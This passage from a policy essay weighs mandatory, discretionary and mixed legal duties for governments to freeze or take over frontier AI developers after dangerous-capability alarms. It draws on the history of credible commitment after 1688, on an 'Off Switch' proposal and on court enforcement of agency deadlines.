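After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and met every year, and from 1701 the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also just replaced one king, which gave his successors reason to be careful. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to 3 percent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that the Crown could borrow far more because limits on its power had made its promises believable.

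Later research has weakened the story. Gregory Clark (1996) found no sign in the returns on land and other private assets that 1688 had made property safer. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that the government's borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for decades, and depended heavily on wars. David Stasavage argued that lenders trusted the government more when the Whigs, the party with closer ties to creditors, were in power, which would imply that the new institutions worked best when the people running them wanted the debts paid.

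The promise of restraint would probably have similar supporters. Once a frontier developer lists its shares, millions of savers may own some through pension funds and would object to an improper seizure. The promise to act has less reliable support, because the people it protects are scattered and most will never know which disaster they avoided. A law could partly make up for this by requiring someone, such as a congressional committee or an inspector general, to ask why officials had not acted.

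### The case for discretion

A list of triggers covers only the dangers its drafters thought of. A law written around biological weapons, hacking and loss of control might not cover a model extraordinarily good at manipulating voters. If courts read the list as complete, officials would have to wait for Congress to act while the danger grew.

If the threshold is known, developers also know how far they can go. If officials will act at a test score of 60, a company can train a model to score 59. If they might act anywhere between 40 and 60, a cautious company stops near 40. Uncertainty adds some caution, but it also discourages harmless work and gives officials more room to target a company they dislike.

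A rigid duty can force a harmful takeover when the test is wrong, as in the false alarm above, or when the developer already has the danger under control. If OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra were adequate, for example, a law requiring a takeover at the Critical level would have put people who had never used those safeguards in charge of them, in place of the team that built them.

Kydland and Prescott's case for rules has limits here too. They wanted economists to use a tested theory to compare rules and choose one that works well, but nobody has a tested theory of how AI capabilities lead to disasters. Anthropic writes in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Congress is unlikely to write a more precise rule than the company that builds the models.

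Governments can prepare to act without promising to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want countries to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to halt dangerous AI development. They favor an eventual halt, but argue that people who disagree should still want the ability to stop. In the decision rule, this preparation would reduce disruption without increasing the penalty for backing down. Officials could then act on an unforeseen danger, and would face less pressure to act on a false alarm than if they had promised to act.

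These arguments apply much more strongly to the promise to act than to the promise of restraint. Officials may need freedom to decide how to respond to a strange new model, but they have much less need to be free to take over a company when nobody has found any danger.

### Mandatory, discretionary or mixed?

| Design | What officials must do after an alarm | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
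| Mandatory | Take the stated measure | Developers know what will happen | False alarms lead to action |
| Discretionary | Nothing in particular | Officials can respond to the facts | They can delay or choose targets for political reasons |
| Mixed | Decide by a deadline and give reasons | Delay becomes visible | Officials can write weak reasons |

A mandatory measure does more good than harm on average if the share of alarms that are real is greater than the disruption it causes divided by the harm it averts when an alarm is real. Suppose a takeover would prevent 100 units of damage from a real danger. If a rehearsed plan limits the disruption to 40 units, a mandatory takeover is worthwhile when more than 40 percent of alarms are real. If there is no plan and the disruption is 80 units, more than 80 percent must be real. A short freeze on moving or releasing the weights might avert only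 half the damage but cause just 2 units of disruption, so it would be worthwhile if more than 4 percent of alarms were real.

About half of a good test's alarms could be false, so the law could reasonably make the freeze mandatory and the takeover optional. It could give a named official ten days after the alarm to choose a step-in, a milder measure or an end to the freeze, and require the official to explain the decision in writing.

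American courts can enforce a duty of this kind to some extent. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency could not refuse to regulate greenhouse gases from cars for reasons unrelated to the Clean Air Act. The agency had to decide whether the gases endangered the public, or explain why it couldn't. In December 2009, more than two and a half years later, it found that they did. An AI law would need much shorter deadlines and would have to specify who could sue over a missed one.

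The law would also have to specify what happens if the official doesn't decide in time. Officials could avoid a difficult decision by waiting if the freeze then ended, and could ruin a company without giving a reason if it continued indefinitely. On the eleventh day, the law could send the case to a judge, who would order an immediate decision and could extend the freeze by at most a week.

If a danger was not on the list, officials could ask a judge for the same short freeze while Congress considered adding it, but they could not take over the developer on that ground alone. This limit would leave the state with too little power if an unforeseen danger required a full takeover within days, but investors would not believe a promise of restraint without it.
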